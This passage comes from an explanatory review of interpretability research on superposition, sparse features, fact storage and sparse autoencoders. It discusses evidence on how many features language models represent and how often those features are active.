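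The balance may also differ between layers. Most of these experiments used layers about halfway through the models, but at a layer about four-fifths of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that does not help with the next token. If so, a count from one layer could not represent the whole model.

### A million things in twenty dimensions

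Tasks that share parts weaken a different step in the argument, the inference from many tasks to many directions. Twenty yes-or-no attributes can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) things, yet they need only 20 perpendicular directions and cause no interference. If all combinations are equally common, each attribute is on half the time and an average thing has ten of them on, so the code is not sparse.

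Giving each of the million things its own direction would take about 110 dimensions by the earlier formula for linear readout, even with only one active at a time. Both codes can identify the same million things, so we can't infer how many features a model has from how many things it can tell apart.

The informal essay *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes composition from superposition using examples of coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects. A local code has 16 neurons, one for each object, and one fires at a time. A compositional code has four neurons for colours and four for shapes, and two fire at a time. A dense code gives each object a binary number, so it needs only four neurons, of which two fire on average.

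Olah argues that the compositional and dense codes save neurons in unrelated ways. The compositional code has features for colours and shapes instead of objects. The dense code keeps a separate feature for each object and puts them all in superposition, so it can represent only one object at a time and has no simple way to read off a colour.

Composition and superposition also compete for the same capacity. A layer that can store 20 bits has about a million distinguishable states, which is enough for 20 features if they can occur in any combination, or about a million if only one can be active at a time. For the cases in between, the table shows how many features are possible if every set of the given size needs its own state.

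| Features active at once | Features that fit in 20 bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,448 |
| 5 | 43 |
| 10 | 22 |
| Any number | 20 |

If two features can be active at once instead of one, the number of features that 20 bits can encode falls from a million to fewer than 1,500. A real layer can store far more than 20 bits, though reading the features with simple probes takes additional room. The same trade-off applies, because a model can have a great many features only if it rules out most combinations of them.

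Many combinations of features rarely occur in text. A word is seldom both French and German, and a document is seldom both a legal letter and a recipe. Olah points out that this leaves states unused, which the layer can use to represent more features in superposition. Thorpe's fourth code similarly represents both colours and shapes as overlapping groups of neurons. Composition is therefore a problem for the sparsity assumption only if a model relies on a modest number of parts that are each active much of the time.

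### Combinations that need their own feature

A model cannot represent everything with shared parts, because some combinations have consequences that the parts do not predict. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone suggests basketball, since most people with either name have nothing to do with it. A neuron with a threshold can compute the AND of the two names, which gives the player a separate feature that later layers can connect to Chicago or to basketball.

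Even a neuron with a threshold cannot detect some combinations. Olah's example is a neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. Suppose black, white, circle and triangle contribute b, w, c and t to the neuron's input. Both b + c and w + t must be above the threshold, while b + t and w + c must be below it. But each pair of sums adds up to b + w + c + t, so this total would have to be both more and less than twice the threshold. With a local code, the neuron can add the outputs for the two objects it should detect.

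A local code can also represent several objects at once. In a compositional code, a red circle and a blue square activate the same features ("red", "blue", "circle" and "square") as a blue circle and a red square, so the code doesn't distinguish the two pairs. The legal letter raises the same problem, since a model has to represent which of the two parties owes the money. A transformer can partly avoid this by keeping information about each party at different tokens, but when one activation has to describe both, the model needs another way to connect each party with its role.

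How many combinations of parts need their own feature is an open question, but even a small share would be a large number. A model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs. If 99 per cent of these pairs could be represented by the features for their parts, the remaining one per cent would still need about 5,000 extra features, five times the number of parts. Most of these extra features would rarely be active. They could therefore make up most of the model's features even if most of the features active on a typical input were for parts.

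A successful linear probe for a general attribute such as "red" is not evidence that a model composes its representations from such attributes. Olah notes that the probe also works on the local code, which has no feature for red, by adding up the outputs for all the red objects.

Experiments on artificial data suggest that transformers favour shared parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated text from five parallel hidden processes. At each step, every process produced one of three or four symbols, and the five symbols together determined which of 432 tokens appeared. The transformer received only the tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one represented five symbols.

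To predict the next token, the network has to track what the text so far reveals about the five hidden processes, each of which has three possible states. Tracking the processes separately takes ten dimensions, two for each, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, about ten dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance in the activations, whereas tracking every combination would have needed 135 dimensions to contain the same share. The main network's width of only 120 might have forced it to use fewer dimensions, but networks of width 480 gave similar results.

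All five parts were relevant on every token, so the network had learned a compact code with no sparsity. Shai and colleagues then made the processes depend on each other in a way that separate tracking could not fully capture. The networks still began by tracking the processes separately, and only gradually added dimensions for the interactions. This is roughly what we would expect if models learn shared parts first and exceptions later. But the experimenters built the five parts into the data, so the result doesn't show how much of natural language divides up this neatly.

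### Days of the week on a circle

Parts need not be yes-or-no attributes. A language model could represent the days of the week with seven unrelated directions, or with seven points in a shared two-dimensional space. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports representations of the second kind in real models, with the points arranged in a circle.

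A feature is irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift separates it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates depend on each other and both are usually nonzero. Latitude and longitude do not qualify, because they can be separated into two independent numbers. A set of dog breeds with one direction each does not qualify either, because only one breed is active at a time.

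A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tends to cover a multi-dimensional feature with many similar latents, which should then appear as a group. Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in the smallest GPT-2 model, they found days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Days ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

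They then tested whether models use the circles, with 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Guessing would give about 7 correct answers for days and 12 for months.

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task, so having a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for a day or month to another point on its circle and set everything else in that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, so in those layers the position on the circle carried most of the information the task needed.

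The circles affect how we count both features and tasks. If each day had its own direction, there would be seven features, each active about a seventh as often as a feature for days in general. A circle is a single feature that is active for all seven days. Similarly, "two days from Monday" and "two days from Thursday" are separate facts if the days have unrelated directions, but on a circle the model can compute both with the same rotation. The 49 combinations of starting day and offset could therefore be a single, more common task rather than 49 rare ones.

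Engels and colleagues keep the many sparse features of superposition in their revised hypothesis, but they allow each feature to occupy a small space of its own instead of a single direction. They found few clear examples of features with more than one dimension. One member of the team later reported that among about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B, only the days and months looked clearly interesting. The team doesn't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them, for example because many have more than two dimensions.

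### What the arrangement of directions adds

The order of the days points to a wider gap in the superposition hypothesis, which in its simplest form doesn't specify where feature directions lie, as long as they interfere little. Suppose we replaced a layer's feature directions with random, nearly perpendicular ones, but kept the same features active on the same inputs, so that sparsity didn't change. Tuesday would no longer lie between Monday and Wednesday, and a circuit that used the circle would stop working.

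Other evidence suggests that the arrangement of latent directions matters more generally. Two-dimensional maps of SAE latents show clusters of related meanings, which random directions would not produce. When a larger dictionary splits one latent into several narrower ones, the new directions tend to lie close together. This would benefit a model that treats similar things similarly, because a circuit that responds to one direction also responds to its neighbours. Tasks that look separate in a list of latents may therefore share a good deal of computation.

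The arrangement may well arise because certain features tend to occur together. When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the month words in their Wikipedia data, before training any network, the months already formed a circle. Their toy network reproduced the circle and placed "Christmas" near "December". Such circles are still relevant, because the larger models in Engels and colleagues' experiments relied on them to answer questions.

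None of this shows that many features are active at once, because a layer can have carefully arranged directions and still use only a few of them on each token. Deciding what the features are is a harder problem. In a space where every sentence is a point and distance reflects difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats would lie near other sentences about boats and near other sentences about blue things. An SAE might then find sparse latents for "boat" and "blue", even if the model used only the distances.

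## What do rarely used facts show about rare features?

Language models store many facts that are useful on almost no inputs. This is good evidence that they have rarely used latent tasks, but much weaker evidence that they have rarely active features, because a model can store a fact about an obscure person in its weights and retrieve it using only fairly common features. Researchers have found SAE latents for some rare things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but nobody has shown that the most obscure facts have their own directions.

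*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, could list all the boroughs of London and name tens of individual streets in many areas. Hardly any text mentions any one of these streets, so something in the model must matter on very few inputs. If that something is a feature, the model must have an enormous number of features that are almost never active.

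A rarely used fact is information that rarely changes a prediction, although the weights that store it are present on every input. A rarely active feature is a direction that activations rarely contain. A rarely used fact therefore requires a rarely active feature only if the model gives that fact, or the person or place it concerns, its own direction.

### How rare can a fact be?

Models can recall some facts that appear in only a handful of documents, but they miss most of them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used a program to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of text. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions with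 around ten such documents and more than 55 per cent of those with around 10,000.

The English part of BLOOM's training text is 490 gigabytes, or roughly 120 billion tokens at four characters per token. If a fact comes up once in each of ten documents, it helps predict about one token in 12 billion. The model may have even fewer chances to learn the fact, because when Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of the documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

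Some of the correct answers are probably guesses, since a model that knows only that someone was a Florentine poet would often be right to guess Florence. To test whether models learn from these documents, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had also done poorly on those. The experiment therefore confirms that models learn common facts from the documents that mention them, but it doesn't show that this model had learned the rare ones.

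On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so rare facts are not simply harder to understand.

Later work has found the same pattern. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues describe PopQA, a test they built by turning facts from the public database Wikidata into questions and calculating how popular the things in those questions were. They found that models were worse at memorising facts from the long tail, according to *CoLoTa* (2025), which introduces a test of commonsense reasoning about obscure people and things. A review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that larger models have improved on average but still fail persistently on rare knowledge.

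There is no fixed frequency below which models cannot learn a fact. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that good performance on rare questions might take a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters, but they varied only model size in this extrapolation. Learning depends on how many times a fact appears, while sparsity depends on the share of text in which it appears. If the training text is 100 times as long, a fact can be 100 times rarer and still appear the same number of times. Some recent models train on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100 times the English part of BLOOM's training text.

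This evidence at least partly supports the claim about latent tasks, because some of what a model has learned matters for very few inputs. We still don't know how many tasks are active at once, or whether any of them involves a rare feature.

### How many facts fit into a model?

A large model probably stores more facts than it has neurons, and almost certainly more than it has dimensions. This estimate depends on how much information each parameter can hold and how much of that capacity the model uses for facts.

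*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures how much factual knowledge language models can store, using controlled datasets of facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). It finds that models can store 2 bits per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. The paper estimates that this is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

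Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure using strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Morris and colleagues measured the amount memorised by how much the trained model's predictions reduced the number of bits needed to write down the training strings. As they added more strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised this limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

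A similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Capacity evidently depends on what the model memorises and how it trains, so any count of facts could be several times too high or too low.

A fact takes about 50 bits to store. Picking the subject from a billion possible names takes about 30 bits, picking the kind of fact from a thousand possibilities takes 10, and picking the answer from another thousand takes 10 more. The table is based on this 50-bit figure, Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, and the assumption that one per cent of the model's capacity is used for facts of this kind.

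| Model | Width | Neurons in all layers | Capacity in bits | Facts in 1% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 768 | 37,000 | 250 million | 50,000 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 328,000 | 5.6 billion | 1.1 million |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 4.7 million | 350 billion | 70 million |

The one per cent figure is arbitrary, but the comparison with neurons does not depend on it much. Facts would outnumber neurons if they took up more than about 0.7 per cent of GPT-2's capacity, 0.3 per cent of Pythia's or 0.07 per cent of GPT-3's. The required share is smaller in larger models because each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight for every dimension. A neuron in Pythia 2.8B has 5,120 weights, which could store about 10,000 bits, or 200 facts. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, similarly suggests, based on theory and memorisation experiments, that the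 number of things a model can know grows with the square of its width.

These figures are upper limits on what a model can have learned. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens has room for only about one bit per 500 tokens, so it can't retain most of what it trains on. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise until they reach capacity, then replace some of the memorised detail with general patterns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

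A high capacity is not evidence that features are sparse. The 2 or 3.6 bits per weight is an average over all the weights, so it doesn't show whether each fact is stored in a few weights or in all of them. A model can also know more facts than it has dimensions without having more features than dimensions, because twenty yes-or-no attributes can distinguish a million things.

### Rare facts from common features

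Suppose a model stores which sport each of 100,000 athletes plays, and their names combine 1,000 first names with 1,000 surnames. Before the model looks up an athlete's sport, a layer can represent any of these athletes with 2,000 features, one for each first name and surname. After the lookup, it needs only one feature for each sport. An average athlete accounts for one in 100,000 of these names, but an average first name accounts for one in 1,000, and popular sports are more common still. The combination of "Michael" and "Jordan" is rare, but the weights handle it, using something like an AND gate to turn the two name features into "basketball".

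Memorisation is a natural place to look for computation in superposition. A model cannot fit every fact it has stored about people named Michael into the activation for "Michael", so it has to retrieve the relevant facts after processing the rest of the name. If each fact needs its own AND gate and there are more facts than neurons, the gates must share neurons. But the researchers who ran the 557-circuit test suspect that facts with the same answer share a lookup, in which case there are fewer independent circuits than facts.

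Fact lookups suit shared neurons in one respect, because a model seldom needs more than one at a time. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts about how models recall facts, that a model never has to retrieve the sports of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth on the same token. At any one token, nearly all of its lookups for athletes are irrelevant. This directly supports the claim that few tasks of this type are active at once.

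But a model may retrieve many facts about the same person at once. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the name comes before the words that show which fact is needed. Nanda and colleagues found that his sport was already available on the token "Jordan". They think that early layers retrieve a set of known attributes there, and later layers select from them. If so, a famous name could activate dozens of features, although most would be fairly common ones such as "athlete", "American" and "plays basketball".

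If a model knows dozens of facts about a person, a separate feature for that person might be efficient, since the model could recognise the name once and connect the result to all the facts. The feature would help much less if the model knew only one fact about the person. On this reasoning, rare features should be more likely for fairly well-known people than for the most obscure ones, even though facts about the most obscure people are the most striking examples of rare knowledge.

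### Taking a lookup apart

*Fact Finding*, a Google DeepMind study, investigated how Pythia 2.8B retrieves the sports of 1,500 athletes. The team chose this task because most names give little hint of the sport, so the model has to memorise the answers. They traced the lookup to five consecutive layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. The input to these layers was the sum of a vector for the first name and another for the surname. A linear readout of their output classified the athlete's sport as baseball, basketball or American football with 86 per cent accuracy on a filtered set of names.

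The simplest explanation was that single neurons act as AND gates. Each neuron would recognise the full names of certain athletes and then write out everything the model knew about them, and different athletes could share neurons. This explanation failed three tests:

- Neurons that work directly from the names should not need each other's results. But when the team replaced the signals passing between the five layers with their averages, performance fell.
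- The neurons that recognise Michael Jordan should matter for every fact about him. The team disabled one neuron at a time and measured the effect on nine such facts. A neuron's effect on one fact hardly predicted its effect on another, apart from two facts whose answers were both years.
- Neurons that directly affect the answer should compute the AND themselves. The team measured how much more each responded to a full name than its responses to the separate parts would suggest. In the median case, the neuron's own activation function supplied only about 23 per cent of this extra response, and earlier layers supplied the rest.

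The rival explanation is that early layers scramble, or hash, each name into a nearly unique pattern, which later layers look up. Hashing would help because the input adds the first and last names together, so a single neuron that fires for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. For the same reason, no neuron can detect only black circles and white triangles. Giving the full names unrelated patterns would remove this problem.

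The evidence for hashing was mixed. Pure hashing would not depend on the model's stored facts, so it would not reveal an athlete's sport before the lookup began. Yet a linear probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly from one layer to the next. Familiar names also produced larger outputs than unfamiliar combinations of the same first names and surnames. But the early layers broke up the sum of the two names, and most of their outputs had lost 60 to 70 per cent of this additive structure. The Google DeepMind team therefore rejects pure hashing but thinks a partial version could be true, and says this is very hard to disprove.

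The team found one neuron with a fairly clear role. It usually responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its output with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It also responded to "External" in "External Links". But baseball is a common category, and the team found no equivalent neuron for individual athletes.

In a later post, Google DeepMind's researchers argue that they should have expected to find few meaningful intermediate steps in the lookup. Someone who knows LeBron James's team can infer almost nothing about Donovan Mitchell's. There is no general rule to learn, so computing a general feature would not help the network. We can always describe a neuron by listing its responses, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, but that list is just a lookup table.

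This argument is about whether people can understand the lookup, not how sparse it is. A network with one neuron for each athlete would memorise the same answers and be extremely sparse. Nanda and colleagues' experiments are better evidence because they make the simplest sparse design unlikely in this model, but they cannot rule out every sparse design. The sports of 1,500 athletes contain at most about 2,400 bits of information, whereas the five layers have about 260 million weights. Those layers must also do many other things, and 1,500 examples are too few to determine what each neuron is for. The researchers mention this weakness.

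### How dense lookup could work

A network can memorise many unrelated facts without setting aside a neuron or a weight for any of them. Suppose earlier layers have turned each of 1,500 athletes' names into a random pattern of length 1 across 10,240 neurons, the number in one layer of Pythia 2.8B. A single readout can then store which athletes play baseball if its weights are the sum of the baseball players' patterns minus the sum of everyone else's.

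For any athlete, the readout then returns +1 or −1 from the athlete's own pattern, plus interference from the other 1,499 patterns. Each overlap has variance 1/10,240, so the typical interference is √(1,499/10,240), or about 0.38. The reading has the wrong sign for only about one athlete in 200. Every neuron helps store every fact. Training could probably produce weights that give fewer errors.

In this scheme, a later layer only has to read the direction for baseball, a common feature. A linear probe could still detect Michael Jordan's pattern, because it is nearly perpendicular to the others. A successful probe for a rare person would therefore not show that the model uses a feature for that person. An SAE with enough latents could also assign one to his pattern, and that would not show it either.

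Dense lookup depends on a different kind of sparsity, in which all the neurons can be active but only one name should be present at a time. If the network had to look up a baseball player and a footballer in the same activation, their contributions of +1 and −1 would cancel. Rare facts stored this way would support the claim that few tasks are active on each input, but not the claim that most features are rare.

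There is independent evidence that models spread their facts out. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found that several independent mechanisms each contribute to the answer. If one mechanism boosts things associated with the Colosseum and another boosts countries, both boost Italy. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, an online overview, describes experiments in which researchers could change a fact by editing weights away from where the model seemed to store it. Editing a few weights often failed to change everything connected with the fact.

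If recalling a fact depends on several mechanisms, each of them may also help recall many other facts. For example, a mechanism that makes country names more likely could help whenever a sentence needs a country. Recalling a rarely used fact would then be a rare combination of common tasks, and counting it as a separate rare task would make the model look sparser than it is.

### Latents for rare things

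The most direct evidence for rare features comes from SAEs. Templeton and colleagues trained three of them on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and tested which concepts had latents of their own. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. A language model described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept.

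They compared the results with how often each concept appears in text, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common elements almost always had a latent, whereas rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

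| Latents in the dictionary | Latents that never fired | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Just below 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Just below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Just below 1 in 12 million |

This is good evidence that activations contain information specific to concepts that appear only about once in ten million tokens. If each live latent matched a feature, this evidence would also support two versions of the sparsity assumption, that most features are rare and that features far outnumber dimensions. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but the guesses in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* are around 8,000 to 12,000, so the largest dictionary has roughly a thousand live latents per dimension.

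The regular relationship, however, reveals more about the dictionaries than about the model. Under Zipf's law, a common pattern in word frequencies, the millionth most common concept is about a tenth as frequent as the hundred-thousandth. A dictionary that covers the most common concepts first will therefore always stop at a frequency of roughly one divided by its size. This cutoff falls as the dictionary grows, so we cannot infer from it how rare the model's own features get.

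An absent latent is also hard to interpret. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model has many more features, which larger dictionaries might find. But they note that a model can also identify something by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. To decide between these explanations, one would have to find a latent for a missing borough and test whether removing its direction removes what the model knows about that borough and little else.

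The case for a real feature is stronger for some better-known things. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, although they trained the SAE only on text. A latent that had only memorised strings of words would not do that. The bridge is also a fairly rare topic. For Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers had Claude search 160,000 snippets, or about 20 million tokens, and found too few references to the bridge to measure how reliably the latent detects them.

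Other latents respond to the names and descriptions of individual people, including Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin. These people are far better known than a typical athlete in *Fact Finding*, which fits the idea that a separate feature is more useful when the model has learned many facts about the person. The larger outputs that Nanda and colleagues found for familiar names could come from a single feature for familiar names in general. That feature would not be rare, because it would be active on every familiar name.

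A latent for a rare concept can still be active often. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the tokens where the bridge latent is active are in text unrelated to the bridge, where the latent often has a low value. Researchers chose its name from the text where its value was highest. The overall figures are compatible with this. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the average frequency of the 12 million live latents could be as high as one token in 40,000. That is about 300 times the frequency of the rarest concepts that usually have a latent. A minority of very common latents could explain the difference, as could weak responses to unrelated text.

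Concepts and latents do not always match one to one. When researchers at Anthropic searched for text about broader concepts, such as brain science, they found some evidence that several latents together represent each concept. If so, the frequency of a single latent understates how often the model represents the concept.

### Features too rare to find

Most of a model's features could be too rare for any SAE to find. In its notes, Anthropic calls this possibility the "dark matter" of neural networks. The largest dictionary contained latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude has also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Anthropic estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, and infers that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, which would be more than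 a billion.

The estimate assumes that the model needs a feature for each coffee shop it knows about, which conjunctions and dense lookup call into question. This may be true for some of them, but the model could also identify a coffee shop from its name, its street and the fact that the text is about San Francisco. The notes present dark matter only as a possibility and include a request to treat their contents like remarks at a lab meeting.

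A billion rare features may be possible. According to the earlier formula for linear readout, a layer of width 4,096 has room for them if no more than about 25 features of similar strength are active at once. But storing even one fact about each of a billion things would take about 50 billion bits, at 50 bits per fact. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fill 25 billion parameters, so only a large model could store that much.

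Testing the idea with larger dictionaries would be difficult. If a concept has to appear a fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn a latent for it, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of latents. An SAE would need a trillion activations to get 1,000 examples of a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The usual way of identifying dead latents would also fail, because a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 90 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. Templeton and colleagues counted 22 million latents as dead. Some of these could have been rare instead, although the researchers attribute the large number to the training method and expect improvements to reduce it.

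Counting the active features on each token would not reveal rare features either, since a billion features that were each active on one token in a billion would add only one to the average count.

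## How many features are active when researchers measure them?

Measurements of real activations have given counts from about 20 to almost 300 active features per token, far below the width of a large model. Most of the methods count active entries in a dictionary of directions, and none counts the model's features directly. The result depends on the dictionary's size, how weak an entry can be and still count, and often a setting that the experimenters choose. The measurements show that a modest number of directions accounts for much of an activation, but the active count k remains uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

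### An early test with controls

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made the most direct attempt to measure sparsity in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They compared language model activations with artificial data whose sparsity they knew, including data with no sparse features.

Like an SAE, their method, sparse coding, learns a dictionary by minimizing the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. But an SAE computes all its coefficients in one step, whereas Deng and colleagues chose them one at a time. They took the direction that overlapped most with the activation, subtracted its contribution, and repeated this with the remainder until no direction would get a positive coefficient.

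The obvious measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero coefficients, but it treats a coefficient of 0.01 like a coefficient of 1. The final value of the penalised error is no better, because it changes when one rescales the activations. Deng and colleagues therefore proposed two other measures. The average coefficient norm divides the sum of the coefficients by the largest one. The normalised loss adds a charge for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct:

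normalised loss = (sum of coefficients) / (largest coefficient) + (squared error) / (λ × largest coefficient)

Each quantity is an average over activations. If an activation has one coefficient of 1, two of 0.5 and ten of 0.01, then thirteen are nonzero, but their sum divided by the largest is only 2.1. These measures weight each feature by its strength relative to the strongest one, so they fall below k whenever strengths vary.

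To test the measures, Deng and colleagues generated activations with 256 dimensions from 1,024 features with random directions. Each active feature had a random strength between 0 and 1, and the researchers took the combined strength as the correct answer, so 20 active features counted as about 10. Both new measures followed the correct answer closely until it reached about 20, then levelled off. Researchers can therefore use them to confirm that a layer is very sparse, but not to distinguish a moderately sparse layer from a much denser one.

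The researchers also used three controls without sparse features. The first followed a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. The second had equally random directions but widely varying lengths. In the third, every coordinate had the same size and a random sign. Both new measures clearly separated the sparse data from all three controls. The plain count did not separate it from the control with varying lengths, and the penalised error did not separate it from the normal distribution.

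### What the test found in small models

Deng and colleagues first applied the normalised loss to token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any layer has processed it. They used small versions of BERT (an older type of language model that fills in missing words), models trained on children's stories, and GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, another open model. The values were much lower than for normally distributed data and lay within the range where the measure had proved accurate, about 20 or less. They increased with the width of the embeddings, but more slowly than the width did. Some of the directions made sense, such as those for "season" in GPT-2, whose embedding split into directions for television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

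An embedding has no context, so this result concerns only what a model represents about a word on its own. To measure later layers, Deng and colleagues ran four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. All layers were sparse by the normalised loss. The embeddings were the sparsest, the next layers were less sparse, and the last layers were sparser again. The team suggests that a model accumulates features over its early layers, then keeps mainly those it needs for its prediction.

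The low values could also come from uneven variance, which the controls don't rule out. All three had equal variance in every direction, but real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If most of the variance lies in a few dozen directions, a few dozen coefficients will reconstruct most of any activation, even if the same features are always active. A fairer control would be normally distributed data with the same uneven variance as the model's activations.

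The artificial data also had only four or eight features per dimension. Deng and colleagues warn that their measures may work less well with many more, because sums of features start to look normally distributed. They also lacked the computing power to adapt λ to each of the later layers. A fixed penalty has less effect where activations are longer, which could account for some of the difference between layers. Finally, 20 is not a low count for such narrow models, since the earlier formula for linear readout gives a limit of only about 11 features active at full strength in a layer of width 768 with 6,000 features.

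### The count that an SAE returns

Later work turned to SAEs, which can handle much larger models and dictionaries. Researchers can always count an SAE's active latents, but their own training choices largely determine the count. A stronger sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents active, and in a TopK SAE, researchers set the number, K, before training.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, studied how well TopK SAEs reconstruct activations for different values of K and different numbers of latents n. They trained SAEs on a layer three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and on one five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, a much larger model from OpenAI. For GPT-4, the following formula fitted the error:

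error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln K ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

The SAE's error is divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so a value of 0.3 means that the SAE fails to explain 30 per cent of the variance. The table lists values calculated from the formula.

| Active latents (K) | 131,072 latents | 1 million latents | 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
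| 32 | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| 64 | 37% | 31% | 26% |
| 128 | 34% | 28% | 23% |

The last column is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents, but they lacked the computing power to train it until its error stopped falling.

In the formula, the error falls gradually as K increases. With a million latents, each doubling of K lowers the first term by about 20 per cent. If every activation consisted of about 50 features of similar strength, the error would instead fall steeply until K reached 50 and then hardly at all. The gradual decline would fit activations with a few strong features and a long tail of weaker ones, but also activations whose weaker part has no sparse structure. Either way, researchers cannot tell from the error how many features are active.

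The number of latents needed also depends on the size of the dictionary. The formula predicts that 128 active latents from a dictionary of a million reconstruct GPT-4's activations about as well as 48 from a dictionary of 16 million. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. One active latent per token would then reconstruct the activations perfectly but reveal nothing about the model.

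The second term of the formula, which does not shrink as the dictionary grows, amounts to nearly a fifth of the variance. This surprised Gao and colleagues, because a large enough dictionary could in principle remove all error. They suspect that some components of activations have less structure than others, and that some may be as unstructured as random noise. If so, a sum of a few features would describe only part of an activation, however many latents the SAE had.

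The average latent is active on a fraction K/n of tokens. With 32 active latents per token (K) and a dictionary of 131,072 latents (n), that is one token in 4,096, whatever the text contains. The low average frequency of an SAE's latents is therefore not independent evidence that a model's features are rare.

To measure how much the reconstruction misses, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest SAE. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The SAE had left out information that mattered for prediction, so GPT-4 may well use more features on a token than the SAE was allowed to activate.

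### Why experimenters cannot simply raise K

Raising K reduces the error, but it eventually defeats the purpose of an SAE. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, SAEs with a K of 256, and especially 512, used many latents on a large share of tokens, much as PCA uses the same directions for every token. The latents also became harder to interpret. An SAE is therefore a poor tool for finding out whether hundreds of features are active in a layer of this width.

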